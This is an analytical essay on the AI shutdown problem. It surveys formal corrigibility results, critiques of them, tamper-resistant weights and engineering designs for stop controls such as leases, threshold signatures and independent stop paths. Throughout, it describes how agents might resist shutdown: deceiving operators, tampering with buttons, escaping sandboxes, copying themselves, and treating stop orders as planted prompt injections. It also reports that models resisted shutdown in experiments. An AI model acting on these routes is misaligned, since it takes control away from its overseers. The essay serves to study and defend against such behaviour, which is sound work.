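Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) formalized the problem in *Corrigibility*. They consider an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score under its goal. Such an agent can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. They define a corrigible agent as one that must accept correction and shutdown, must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, should tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must preserve the programmers' control as it changes itself or builds other agents.

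For an agent with a shutdown button, they set five criteria. Its goal should:

1. make it shut down if somebody presses the button;
2. give it no reason to prevent the press;
3. give it no reason to press the button itself or get somebody else to;
4. give it reason to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown orders;
5. otherwise let it get on with its task.

The obvious design rewards the agent for its task if nobody presses the button, and gives it a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10 points and the programmers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing. The agent can cut that chance to 10 per cent by misleading them, but the effort reduces its task reward to 9 points. Leaving the button alone yields 5 + 0.5c on average, while misleading them yields 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, or 8.1 + 0.1c, which is higher whenever c is below 7.75. If the same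 effort could instead raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent, it would yield 0.9 + 0.9c, which beats leaving the button alone when c is above 10.25. An agent with too small a reward for shutting down has a reason to deceive people to stay on, and one with too large a reward might misbehave to get itself switched off. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results.

The agent leaves the button alone when the reward is between the two figures, but this range shrinks as manipulation takes less effort. If manipulation takes no effort, only a reward of exactly 10 keeps the agent from interfering with the button. At that reward, the agent also gains nothing by keeping the button working.

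Programmers could penalize deception, but the agent would then have a reason to look for tricks that their definition of deception does not cover. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five criteria.

### Agents that are unsure of their goal

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) proposes leaving the agent uncertain about what people want. Such an agent can treat a person's decision to press its off switch as evidence that its plan is bad. It then has a reason to keep the switch working, because disabling it would lose that information.

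This depends on the agent interpreting the evidence correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives an example in which a programmer may have made a sign error. The agent has a 10 per cent chance of having the wrong formula for its owner's preferences. Separately, there is an even chance that a certain action would lose the owner 50 points. In 5 per cent of cases the action is harmful and the formula is wrong, so the agent scores the harm as a gain of 54. No order changes its choice, because under the wrong formula the action looks good whatever the owner prefers. These cases lower the owner's average result by 2.5 points, and since the owner can never gain more than 2 points in the others, the agent is not worth using.

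Adding a shutdown button does not help if the faulty agent decides for itself whether to obey. Carey next supposes that the programmers have hard-coded obedience to the button. The owner can then ask for a safe action worth 1 point and shut the agent down if it heads for the dangerous action instead. This strategy earns 0.9 points on average. But if the agent can find a path that avoids the point where the button works, the faulty version takes that path and the losses return. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified module working correctly rather than on the agent's whole model of what people value.

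### Thornley's three theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) extends the analysis to a wider class of agents. Here, an agent "prefers" something if it behaves as if it wants it, whether or not it has feelings about it.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. If the agent prefers the outcome in which it keeps running, it will reliably try to prevent the press, and if it prefers to shut down, it will try to cause the press. Thornley assumes that the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available, and that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Thornley also assumes that the agent looks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, doesn't care how probability is divided among outcomes it ranks equally, and has no objection to tampering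 with the button as such.

This result does not apply to an agent with no preference between running and shutting down, but the second theorem shows that a useful agent can rarely lack such a preference. The theorem also assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes, even if only to rank them as equal. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover zero to five before either an early or a late shutdown. That makes 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. The agent prefers more facts to fewer among runs of the same length, so it can rank each short run as equal to at most one long run. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs, and each preference can give it a reason to tamper with the button.

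Tampering takes time and effort, which might deter an agent. Thornley's third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, meaning the more willing it is to accept less now for more later, the more it will give up to avoid shutdown. The theorem again assumes consistent and complete preferences, and also that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when it shuts down. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and sees no value in an extra day on which it discovers nothing. It will give up today's 50 facts if that prevents a shutdown tomorrow and lets it find the 101. Patience also makes an agent useful for long projects, so developers cannot remove it without losing much of what they wanted.

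Developers could train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that they could be confident of the result because there are many ways to tamper. The agent could make a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one, or build a copy of itself that ignores the button. Training against each method might produce a general aversion to tampering or only an aversion to those methods, and nobody can yet tell which. Even a general aversion might be too weak if the agent saw an unusually large gain from tampering.

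### Whether a request changes the agent's choice

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it shows how hard it would be to stop an agent on the verge of a catastrophe. The first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad compares this agent to a dog that would rather eat something it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to stop gives the agent evidence that continuing may end badly. It also makes tampering an act of disobedience, which matters to an agent that considers people's wishes. Thornley's assumption that the agent has no objection to tampering no longer holds for such an agent.

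This is a good reply to anyone who reads the theorems as a forecast, but it relies on an agent that believes its operator and cares about the operator's wishes. Carey's faulty agent shows how an order can have no effect, and operators most need a stop when something has gone wrong with the agent's goals. Thorstad answers that failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe, and that anyone who expects the second needs to argue for it. That is fair in a debate about human extinction, but an engineer designing a stop needs less evidence, because a faulty agent is worth guarding against even if one is unlikely.

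Thorstad also objects that some remedies reduce an agent's performance. Thornley has explored agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in small grid games, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to prolong the game. The trained agents choose between long and short games more or less at random. If a long game yielded 100 coins and a short one yielded 1, they would average about 50, while an ordinary agent would take the 100. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax, and it can be large. But it arises only where the agent decides how long it will run, and many operators would want to make that decision themselves.

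### Shutdown or obedience as the main goal

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes making shutdown an agent's primary goal and having it do useful work only when it cannot reach its shutdown button. This abandons the criterion that an agent should have no reason to press its own button. The agent works inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The designers make the outer one as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any ability they would consider dangerous also lets the agent out of the inner sandbox to a simple shutdown button. For example, they could set up a web page and tell the agent that a single visit to it opens the inner sandbox. An agent that gained unrestricted internet access, or learned to manipulate people into visiting pages for it, could then shut itself down at once.

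This safety valve doesn't rely on anybody noticing the danger or choosing to act on it. Conitzer raises several objections, though. The agent might shut itself down in a destructive way, or first make changes in the world to ensure its plan succeeds. After each shutdown, developers would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the agent back on. People might also come to depend on an agent that one day finds the way out. The web page adds an access-control problem, because if any visit triggers a shutdown, a stranger who discovers the address can stop the system. Keeping the address secret would reduce that risk, but the address would then be a stop code that the agent and its operators had to protect.

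Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to make corrigibility a model's only goal. Harms argued in an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that a model with another goal, such as curing cancer, has reasons to resist anything that interferes with that goal. Without such a goal, the model would have no reason of its own to stay on. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) suggests ways to train such a model, including practice with simulated operators and attacks designed to provoke incorrigible behaviour. Harms told Wiblin that almost no experimental work had followed and called the approach "extremely dangerous".

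A model without values of its own has no independent reason to refuse a harmful order. It would cooperate fully with anyone who obtained the operator's credentials, so the only protection would be checking who is giving the orders.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to keep an agent's ordinary goal and remove only the incentive to protect it. The method scores each action by the reward the agent would expect if it could block changes to its goal at no cost, so actually blocking a change earns it nothing extra. This worked in small grid games and, through written prompts, with language models. Hudson's agents accept changes that arrive through designated channels, so the operator still has to keep attackers out of those channels. Corrigibility may also limit how independently an agent can work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that keeping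 people informed and in control may require the agent to check in more often than they would like.

### Stop orders that look like planted instructions

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in the web pages, emails or output of other programs that an agent reads. The usual defence is to train the model to take orders only from certain sources, such as the operator's configuration and the user's own messages, and to treat everything else as information. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, and the late-2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec both take this approach to instructions inside documents and tool output.

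A genuine instruction to stop can arrive by the same route. For example, a warehouse manager might notice that an agent is ordering the wrong parts and write "stop ordering" in the spreadsheet it reads. An agent with this training may treat the note as information rather than an instruction, and place the next order.

The defence is still reasonable. If an agent reads 2,000 pages and messages a day and one in a thousand contains a planted order to stop, it meets about 730 forged orders a year. If one genuine order a year also arrives this way, obeying all of them makes sense only if ignoring the genuine order is more than 730 times as bad as obeying a forged one. An operator with another way to stop the agent has little reason to accept so many interruptions. But the manager in the warehouse may not know about the other way, or may lack the password for it.

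An agent can also respond to the note without obeying it, by pausing the orders and asking its operator whether the note is genuine. In this example, that would mean two questions a day. Anthropic's constitution allows this, because it tells Claude to be less suspicious of requests to be more careful than of requests to lift a restriction. An attacker could still flood the agent with fake requests to stop, so the operator would need to limit how often the agent pauses.

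### Weights that resist retraining

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), attackers have consistently needed only dozens of retraining steps to undo the effects of the best methods for safety training and for removing dangerous knowledge.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the safeguards last. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has a safeguard and repeatedly simulates an attack on it. In each round, the program retrains a copy of the model as an attacker would, for 64 steps, and measures how much of the safeguard survives. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will achieve less. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise

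λ₁ × (average safeguard loss after an attack on θ) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary ability in θ),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each aim. Without the second term, the program could resist attack by ruining the model.

They applied 750 rounds of this to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights, then attacked it in up to 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of retraining. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Lower is better, and guessing scores 25.

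| Subject | No safeguard | Best earlier method, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

TAR lowered the model's score on ordinary subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After retraining, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time with TAR and 72.5 per cent without it.

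Independent tests have found such defences weaker than their developers reported. A 2025 version of the open-weight review found that developers often reported resistance to thousands of retraining steps, while independent tests put the best at several hundred. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences. Tampering raised every model above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 while reducing its score on a test of general ability by no more than 10%. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the protected model scored only about 0.18 on the ability test, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected one, partly because it gave answers in the wrong format. *TamperBench* tested refusals, where TAR had always been weaker, so its results do not overturn the figures for dangerous knowledge.

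TAR protects whatever behaviour its users choose, good or bad. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) used it to make a bad behaviour, trained in deliberately, survive later retraining. A developer who hardened a model and then found a flaw in the protected behaviour could have as much trouble changing it as an attacker would. The defence is probably too weak now to obstruct a determined owner for long, but any improvement against attackers is likely to make correction harder too.

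The developer can keep a copy of the model from before the hardening, correct that copy and harden it again. The developer then has to guard the unprotected copy, and people who have downloaded only the hardened model cannot use this method. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) avoids much of the conflict by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The resulting model lacks the dangerous knowledge but has not been trained to resist change, so its owner should be able to correct it in the ordinary way.

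### When persistence turns against the operator

Agents need some resistance to setbacks even when nobody is attacking them. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, points out that an agent is useless for long projects if it gives up at the first difficulty, but that an agent trained to overcome every difficulty may treat human intervention as another obstacle. In controlled experiments, some leading models have interfered with their own shutdown, though Chin knows of no confirmed case outside research settings.

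One possible cause of shutdown resistance is training that rewards an agent mainly for the right final answer. If finishing a task earns 1 point and halting on request earns nothing, the agent forgoes a point each time it halts. Developers can reward halting, but too large a reward would encourage the agent to provoke shutdowns.

The way an operator stops an agent can also make the order hard to recognise. If an operator cancels an agent's password, the agent may receive only an error message, which looks the same as a fault. A persistent agent will try again, then perhaps look for another account or route to the data. Its developers want it to do this when a server has crashed. A separate message saying that a person has ordered a stop would at least let the agent tell the order from a fault.

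### When the chain of command is compromised

A model's chain of command ranks those entitled to instruct it, usually its developer first, then the business that deploys it, then the user. A thief who steals the model's weights takes the top position without any right to it.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorization. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown.

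OpenAI's Model Spec mainly sets out which instructions take priority when they conflict. It also forbids the model to adopt goals of its own, such as preserving itself or evading shutdown, regardless of who is in control. But the model cannot tell from the ranking whether the person writing the top-level instructions is a thief. It would have to infer this from other evidence and fall back on its general rules about harm. The two companies agree about shutdown, but Anthropic gives more explicit guidance on when the model should stop helping.

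Under Anthropic's rule, a model needs to trust people before it works for them, because they may use its work to do harm. It can let people halt it without trusting them, provided that halting is safe. A model that is unsure who is in charge can therefore refuse to work without having to decide whether to fight for control.

One objection is that thieves could switch the model off or retrain it to serve them. Switching it off matters little, since that would only stop their own stolen copy, and they control the machine's power anyway. Retraining is more serious because, as the tests of open-weight models show, it may take little work to turn a passive model into a helpful one, so the rule may delay thieves but will not stop them.

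The argument for training models to be passive rather than to resist is that a model could easily mistake its owner for a thief. Suppose that thieves carry out one in 10,000 training runs, and that a model recognises 99 per cent of those runs but also wrongly suspects 1 per cent of legitimate ones. For every theft it recognised, it would suspect about a hundred legitimate runs. If it then withdrew its help, the developers would notice and investigate, but if it faked the results of its training, they might believe they had corrected a fault that was still there. An attacker could also persuade a model that resists that its real operators were impostors, which could keep a harmful system running. The same lie would cause a passive model to stop unnecessarily.

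This reply is convincing as long as developers protect the weights by other means. It is weaker where abruptly refusing to work is dangerous, for instance if the model controls a chemical process. The model would then have to bring the process to a safe state before becoming passive, which requires it to keep working for people it no longer trusts.

### A stop outside the model's reasoning

All of these training methods leave some doubt about whether a model will shut down when ordered to. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities and safety practices with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends a way to stop a model that does not depend on its cooperation. Its interruptibility principle calls for people to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and for the agent to be unable to tamper with the controls they use.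 It recommends that developers build these controls outside the agent's reasoning and give them the privileges of the system that runs the agent.

In practice, the operator sends the order to the software that supplies the agent with computing time, network access and tools. That software can slow, pause, isolate or end the agent. The order is never in the documents the agent reads, so training the agent to resist planted instructions does not affect the order. The order also works on a model that resists retraining or treats every interruption as an obstacle. Carey's small verified module is a similar idea.

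The Consensus also makes whoever controls the environment where the agent runs responsible for being able to undo the agent's effects, because halting an agent halfway through a set of payments does not return the money already sent.

Like Carey's hard-coded button, an external stop fails if the agent can get around it. An agent that is good at breaking into computers might reach the software that controls it, or start a copy of itself on a machine that software can't reach, so the operator still benefits from training it not to try. The Consensus acknowledges that its practices for agents cover those that malfunction or fall into the wrong hands, but not those that work as built and pursue the wrong goals.

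## Designs that stay open to the operator and closed to the attacker

A stop control outside an AI agent's reasoning, like a shutdown valve in a refinery, is useful only if the operator can trigger it and an attacker cannot. Engineers have several general ways to achieve this, but each leaves some attack possible, so most systems need more than one.

### Permission that runs out

A lease is a permission to run that expires unless the operator renews it, such as an offline licence for an AI chip. It can therefore stop even a machine that nobody can reach. A 2023 European Union regulation on machinery in effect requires a lease lasting a fraction of a second for hand-held tools, which must not carry a risk of running on after the operator lets go of the handles.

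*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the method for computers that keep local copies of shared files. A workstation that fetches a file also gets a lease, which is a promise that for, say, ten seconds, nobody will change the file without the workstation's approval. Before changing the file, the server asks every leaseholder to approve. If one does not answer, the server waits for that lease to run out and then makes the change, so a crashed or disconnected workstation can delay a change by ten seconds at most.

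For a machine that the operator may need to stop, the main choice is how long the lease should last. Suppose the machine renews its lease continually, and link outages last 10 minutes on average and are exponentially distributed, meaning that an outage is no more likely to end in the next minute because it has already lasted an hour. The chance that an outage lasts longer than t minutes is then e^(−t/10). For a 60-minute lease this is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25 per cent. With one outage a day, the results are:

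| Lease | Outages that halt the machine | False stops a year | Longest run after the last renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 37% | 134 | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 18 | 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 0.25% | 0.9 | 60 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 0.0006% | 0.002 | 120 minutes |

If the machine renews a 60-minute lease only every 30 minutes, some outages begin when half the lease has already run out, so the share of outages that halt the machine rises to about 1.6 per cent.

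The last column also shows how long an attacker must jam the link to halt the machine. Anyone who can jam it for an hour can halt a machine with a 60-minute lease. A longer lease makes that attack harder, but it also lets a runaway machine keep running for just as much longer.

The exponential assumption also understates the risk of long outages. Under it, an outage as long as Facebook's seven-hour one in 2021 would practically never happen. Long outages tend to cut off many machines at once, so an operator with a thousand leased machines could lose them all in one outage.

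Gray and Cheriton warn that a machine with a slow clock may keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. They regarded this as a rare fault, but an intruder could cause it deliberately, so the timer should be in hardware that the machine's own software cannot adjust. Anyone who steals the renewal key can also keep the machine running. A lease will stop a machine that nobody can reach, but most renewals will be automatic, so a reachable machine will keep running even if nobody is monitoring it.

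### Easier to stop than to restart

Where halting is safe, one person should be able to stop a machine, but restarting it should require more authorization. An attacker who gets past the weaker check on stopping can cause a false stop, and the stricter check on restarting makes that stop last longer. If false stops happen once a month and approval to restart takes two hours, the machine loses 24 hours of operation a year.

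In return, the operator gets a chance to find out whether the stop worked. On 22 February 1983, the automatic shutdown failed at Salem Unit 1, a nuclear reactor in New Jersey. An operator used the manual stop at almost the same moment, so nobody noticed. The plant restarted, and on 25 February the automatic shutdown failed again. Staff discovered the earlier failure only on 26 February, when they re-examined a computer printout after questions from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to the NRC's safety evaluation. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. It then required all reactor owners to analyse every unscheduled shutdown before deciding whether to restart, and to record enough data to find its cause, as described in the NRC's *Issue 75*.

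An order to stop a system needs stricter checks when stopping is dangerous. ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk* reports a warning that turning off a very large number of British smart meters at once would shock the electricity grid and cause "significant damage". Under the Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, each energy supplier therefore has a limit on how many critical commands it can send in a given period. DCC, which runs the network, quarantines any commands above the limit until the supplier returns a signed file marking each one "Release" or "Delete". A supplier that has never set a limit cannot send any critical commands. If a supplier asks for an unusual limit, DCC phones a senior officer there, using contact details it already holds.

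A supplier with five million meters that disconnects at most 200 homes on a busy day might set its limit at 300. A thief with the supplier's keys could then disconnect 300 homes a day instead of five million, and ordinary commands would still go through without delay. However, a supplier with a genuine reason for a mass disconnection might have to wait up to 24 hours for DCC to act on the signed file. The method also cannot protect a single machine, such as an aircraft, if one false stop would be a disaster.

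### Several signatures on one order

If one key can stop a system, an attacker needs to steal only that key, and an operator who loses it can no longer stop the system. Under threshold approval, n people each hold a private key, and the machine stores the matching public keys. The machine halts only if at least k of the holders have signed the same order. The order identifies the machine and carries a serial number, so an eavesdropper cannot reuse it. Because the signatures are separate, there is no complete code for a spy to steal, unlike with the split codes proposed for nuclear missiles, which somebody has to assemble before sending.

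Suppose five holders have one key each. An attacker has a 5 per cent chance a year of getting any given key, and each holder has a 20 per cent chance of being unreachable when the operator needs to stop the system.

| Signatures needed, out of five | Attacker can forge a stop | Holders cannot order a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.26 |
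| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.67 |

If the operator needs one emergency stop a year, requiring two signatures does the least expected harm across a wide range of judgments about how bad a false stop is compared with a failed one. Requiring three is better only if a false stop is more than about 2.4 times as bad, and requiring one is better only if a failed stop is more than about 32 times as bad.

Adding holders can reduce both risks. With nine holders and four required signatures, the chance of a forged stop is 0.0006 and the chance of a failed one is 0.003, both well below the figures for two out of five. In general, with n holders and k required signatures, an attacker has to steal k keys to forge an order or silence n − k + 1 holders to block one, which here means four keys or six people. Restarting can require more signatures from the same nine holders, such as six.

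These figures assume that the theft of one key, or the absence of one holder, does not affect the chance of the same happening to another. That assumption failed in the thefts from Ronin and Bybit, so holders should work in different organisations and check what they are signing on separate equipment. Collecting four signatures in the middle of the night could still take twenty minutes, so a local emergency button should work without them. Threshold approval suits orders with wide effects, such as halting a whole fleet.

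### When someone can forge the signatures

A signature is evidence of who sent an order only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public key. If somebody finds a way to do that, requiring more signatures adds little protection, because the keys usually all depend on the same mathematics.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses would let an attacker forge signatures. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Even so, both companies now plan to move to those standards in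 the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Newer cryptographic methods can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that it takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and that anyone can verify it by checking that it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. If a machine relied on a scheme vulnerable to such an attack, an attacker could sign an order to stop it or a permit to keep it running. Designers should therefore expect to replace a machine's cryptography more than once.

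Many machines stay in service for a long time. DCC's *Securing energy in a digital world* gives 15 years as the expected life of a smart meter. If a signature scheme has a 5 per cent chance each year of being broken, it has a 54 per cent chance of being broken within those 15 years. DCC's meters can install new software after checking that it is genuine, and an update could give them new keys and algorithms if their hardware can run them. But a meter has to check the update with its old cryptography, so the operator has to make the change before that cryptography is broken. After that, an attacker can send updates too, and could install keys that lock the operator out.

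Other devices hold their public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. If the signature scheme is broken, the operator of a device that obeys signed stop commands can still stop it, but so can anyone who can forge a signature. The operator can prevent these false stops only by disabling the receiver, which also removes the remote stop. With a leased device, an attacker can instead forge renewals and keep it running after the operator has withdrawn permission.

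The owner can sometimes put a newer device in front of the old one. The newer device checks commands with current cryptography and passes on only the valid ones. This works if commands arrive by a cable into a locked cabinet, but not if an attacker can reach the old receiver directly by radio. Where it doesn't work, someone has to replace every device on site.

Designers can build in a one-time stop code from the start as a fallback. The operator keeps a long random number, and the device stores only its hash, a scrambled form from which nobody should be able to recover the number. The device halts when it receives a number that produces the stored hash. This requires no signatures, and copying the device's memory does not reveal the code. However, every device needs its own code, and the operator has to keep the list secret for as long as the devices run. Hash functions can also be broken,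 though good ones have generally been harder to break than signature schemes.

### A stop that shares nothing with the system

Salem Unit 1 had two shutdown breakers, and opening either would have stopped the reactor. On 25 February, both failed to open on the automatic signal because poor maintenance had worn out the same part in each, the device that should open the breaker when that signal arrives. Operators used the manual stop about 30 seconds later, according to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, and it worked because it was wired differently. NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) explains that in designs of this kind the automatic signal reaches only that device, while the manual signal also reaches a separate coil. Both signals still relied on the breakers, so neither could have opened a breaker that had jammed completely.

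Two paths that share even a few weaknesses are much less reliable than two independent ones. Suppose the main path and the backup each fail once in 100 attempts. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of each path's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 900 attempts.

The NRC's staff had once estimated that failed shutdowns with potentially serious consequences would occur about twice in 10,000 reactor-years, 200 times their proposed goal. After Salem, the regulator required reactors of that type to send the automatic signal to the separate coil as well. American law goes further. Under eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, boiling-water reactors must have another way of inserting the control rods that is independent of the main one from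 the sensor's output to the final device. They must also be able to inject a boron solution, which stops the reaction by different physical means. According to NRC's *Implementation of Alternate Rod Injection System (ARI) Diversity Requirements* (1991), the regulator was still pressing one plant's owner that year to confirm that the electronic trip units in its backup differed in kind from those in the main system.

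The designer of a data centre or an AI agent can apply the same principle by listing every network, power supply, program and person the system depends on, and asking of each one whether the shutdown would still work if it failed or an attacker controlled it. Facebook's emergency connection would have failed this check in 2021. A shutdown command that only the team running the system can send would also fail if that team might be deceived or unwilling to act.

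An independent path requires a second set of equipment and people to maintain it. It also gives an attacker another way to cause a false stop, as a second channel does in a plant that halts when either channel trips. Because nobody uses the path day to day, it can break unnoticed.

### Stopping by degrees

A false stop does less harm if the operator can do something milder than a complete halt. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, reactors automatically reduce power in response to some disturbances and shut down if that does not restore the balance. The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), has separate sections on normal, operational and emergency stops.

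The operator of an AI agent that makes payments could slow it by limiting payments per hour, isolate it from outside networks, pause it with its work saved, or halt it and cancel its passwords. Suppose a real danger would do 100 units of harm if nobody acted. The invented figures below illustrate how to choose among these responses.

| Action | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Harm done if it is a false alarm | Best choice when the chance of real danger exceeds |
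|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Isolate | 80 | 5 | 12% |
| Pause | 95 | 20 | 50% |
| Halt | 100 | 100 | 94% |

Each threshold compares an action with the one above it. Isolating the agent instead of slowing it prevents 30 more units of harm if the danger is real and causes 4 more if it is not, so it is worthwhile when the chance of real danger is above 4/34, or about 12 per cent. If the operator could only halt the agent or do nothing, halting would be worthwhile only above 50 per cent. With milder actions available, the operator can start acting at 2 per cent, when the evidence may be little more than an odd log entry.

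Slowing or isolating a system before halting it can cause problems. Isolating a machine may block a later order to halt, so the stop path has to stay open when the other connections close. An agent that is merely slowed can use the extra time to copy itself or hide what it has done, so the operator needs to be able to skip the milder steps and halt it directly. An attacker may also find it easier to provoke a slowdown than a halt, and could keep a service slow for weeks without prompting an investigation. Engineers also have more work, because they have to make every intermediate state safe and test it.

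### Drills

Every stop path needs regular tests, as a plant's safety valves do. If a part develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average and is never tested, there is a 63 per cent chance that it is broken after ten years. With monthly tests, it is out of action only about 0.4 per cent of the time. After the failures at Salem, the plant's owner proposed testing the part that had failed in each breaker every 31 days with a simulated shutdown signal (Houston, *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*).

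Direct evidence on how often untested emergency systems fail is weak. Salem's automatic shutdown failed twice in four days, Google's engineers needed hours to restart their password manager in 2012, and Facebook's emergency connection was down when it was needed. People study such cases because something went wrong, and they rarely publish investigations of emergency systems that work the first time. These cases show that competent organisations can have broken emergency systems without knowing it, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

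Salem's staff discovered that a successful shutdown can hide a broken stop path. The regulator later required plants to test the different shutdown features independently. A drill that checks only whether the machine halts will pass as long as any one stop path works.

Experience with one kind of stop order may not carry over to another. According to Cloudflare (2025), the company had a standard procedure for the kill switch behind its December outage and had already used the switch in several incidents. Testing the switch on each type of rule in a test network would probably have exposed the old bug.

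Passing a few drills doesn't prove that a stop is highly reliable. A stop that fails once in a hundred times has a 74 per cent chance of passing 30 drills in a row. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails less often than that, an operator would need about 300 consecutive successes, or 25 years of monthly drills. Operators can test individual parts much more often than the whole system. These tests find most worn components but may miss faults in how the parts work together.

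Full drills interrupt the service, and some carry the risks of a real restart. The equipment that simulates a shutdown signal also needs protection, since an intruder could use it to stop the system. An attacker who knows the schedule might strike during a drill, when staff expect alarms and may mistake a real one for part of the drill. Staff can agree beforehand on a phrase that means the drill is over and the emergency is real.
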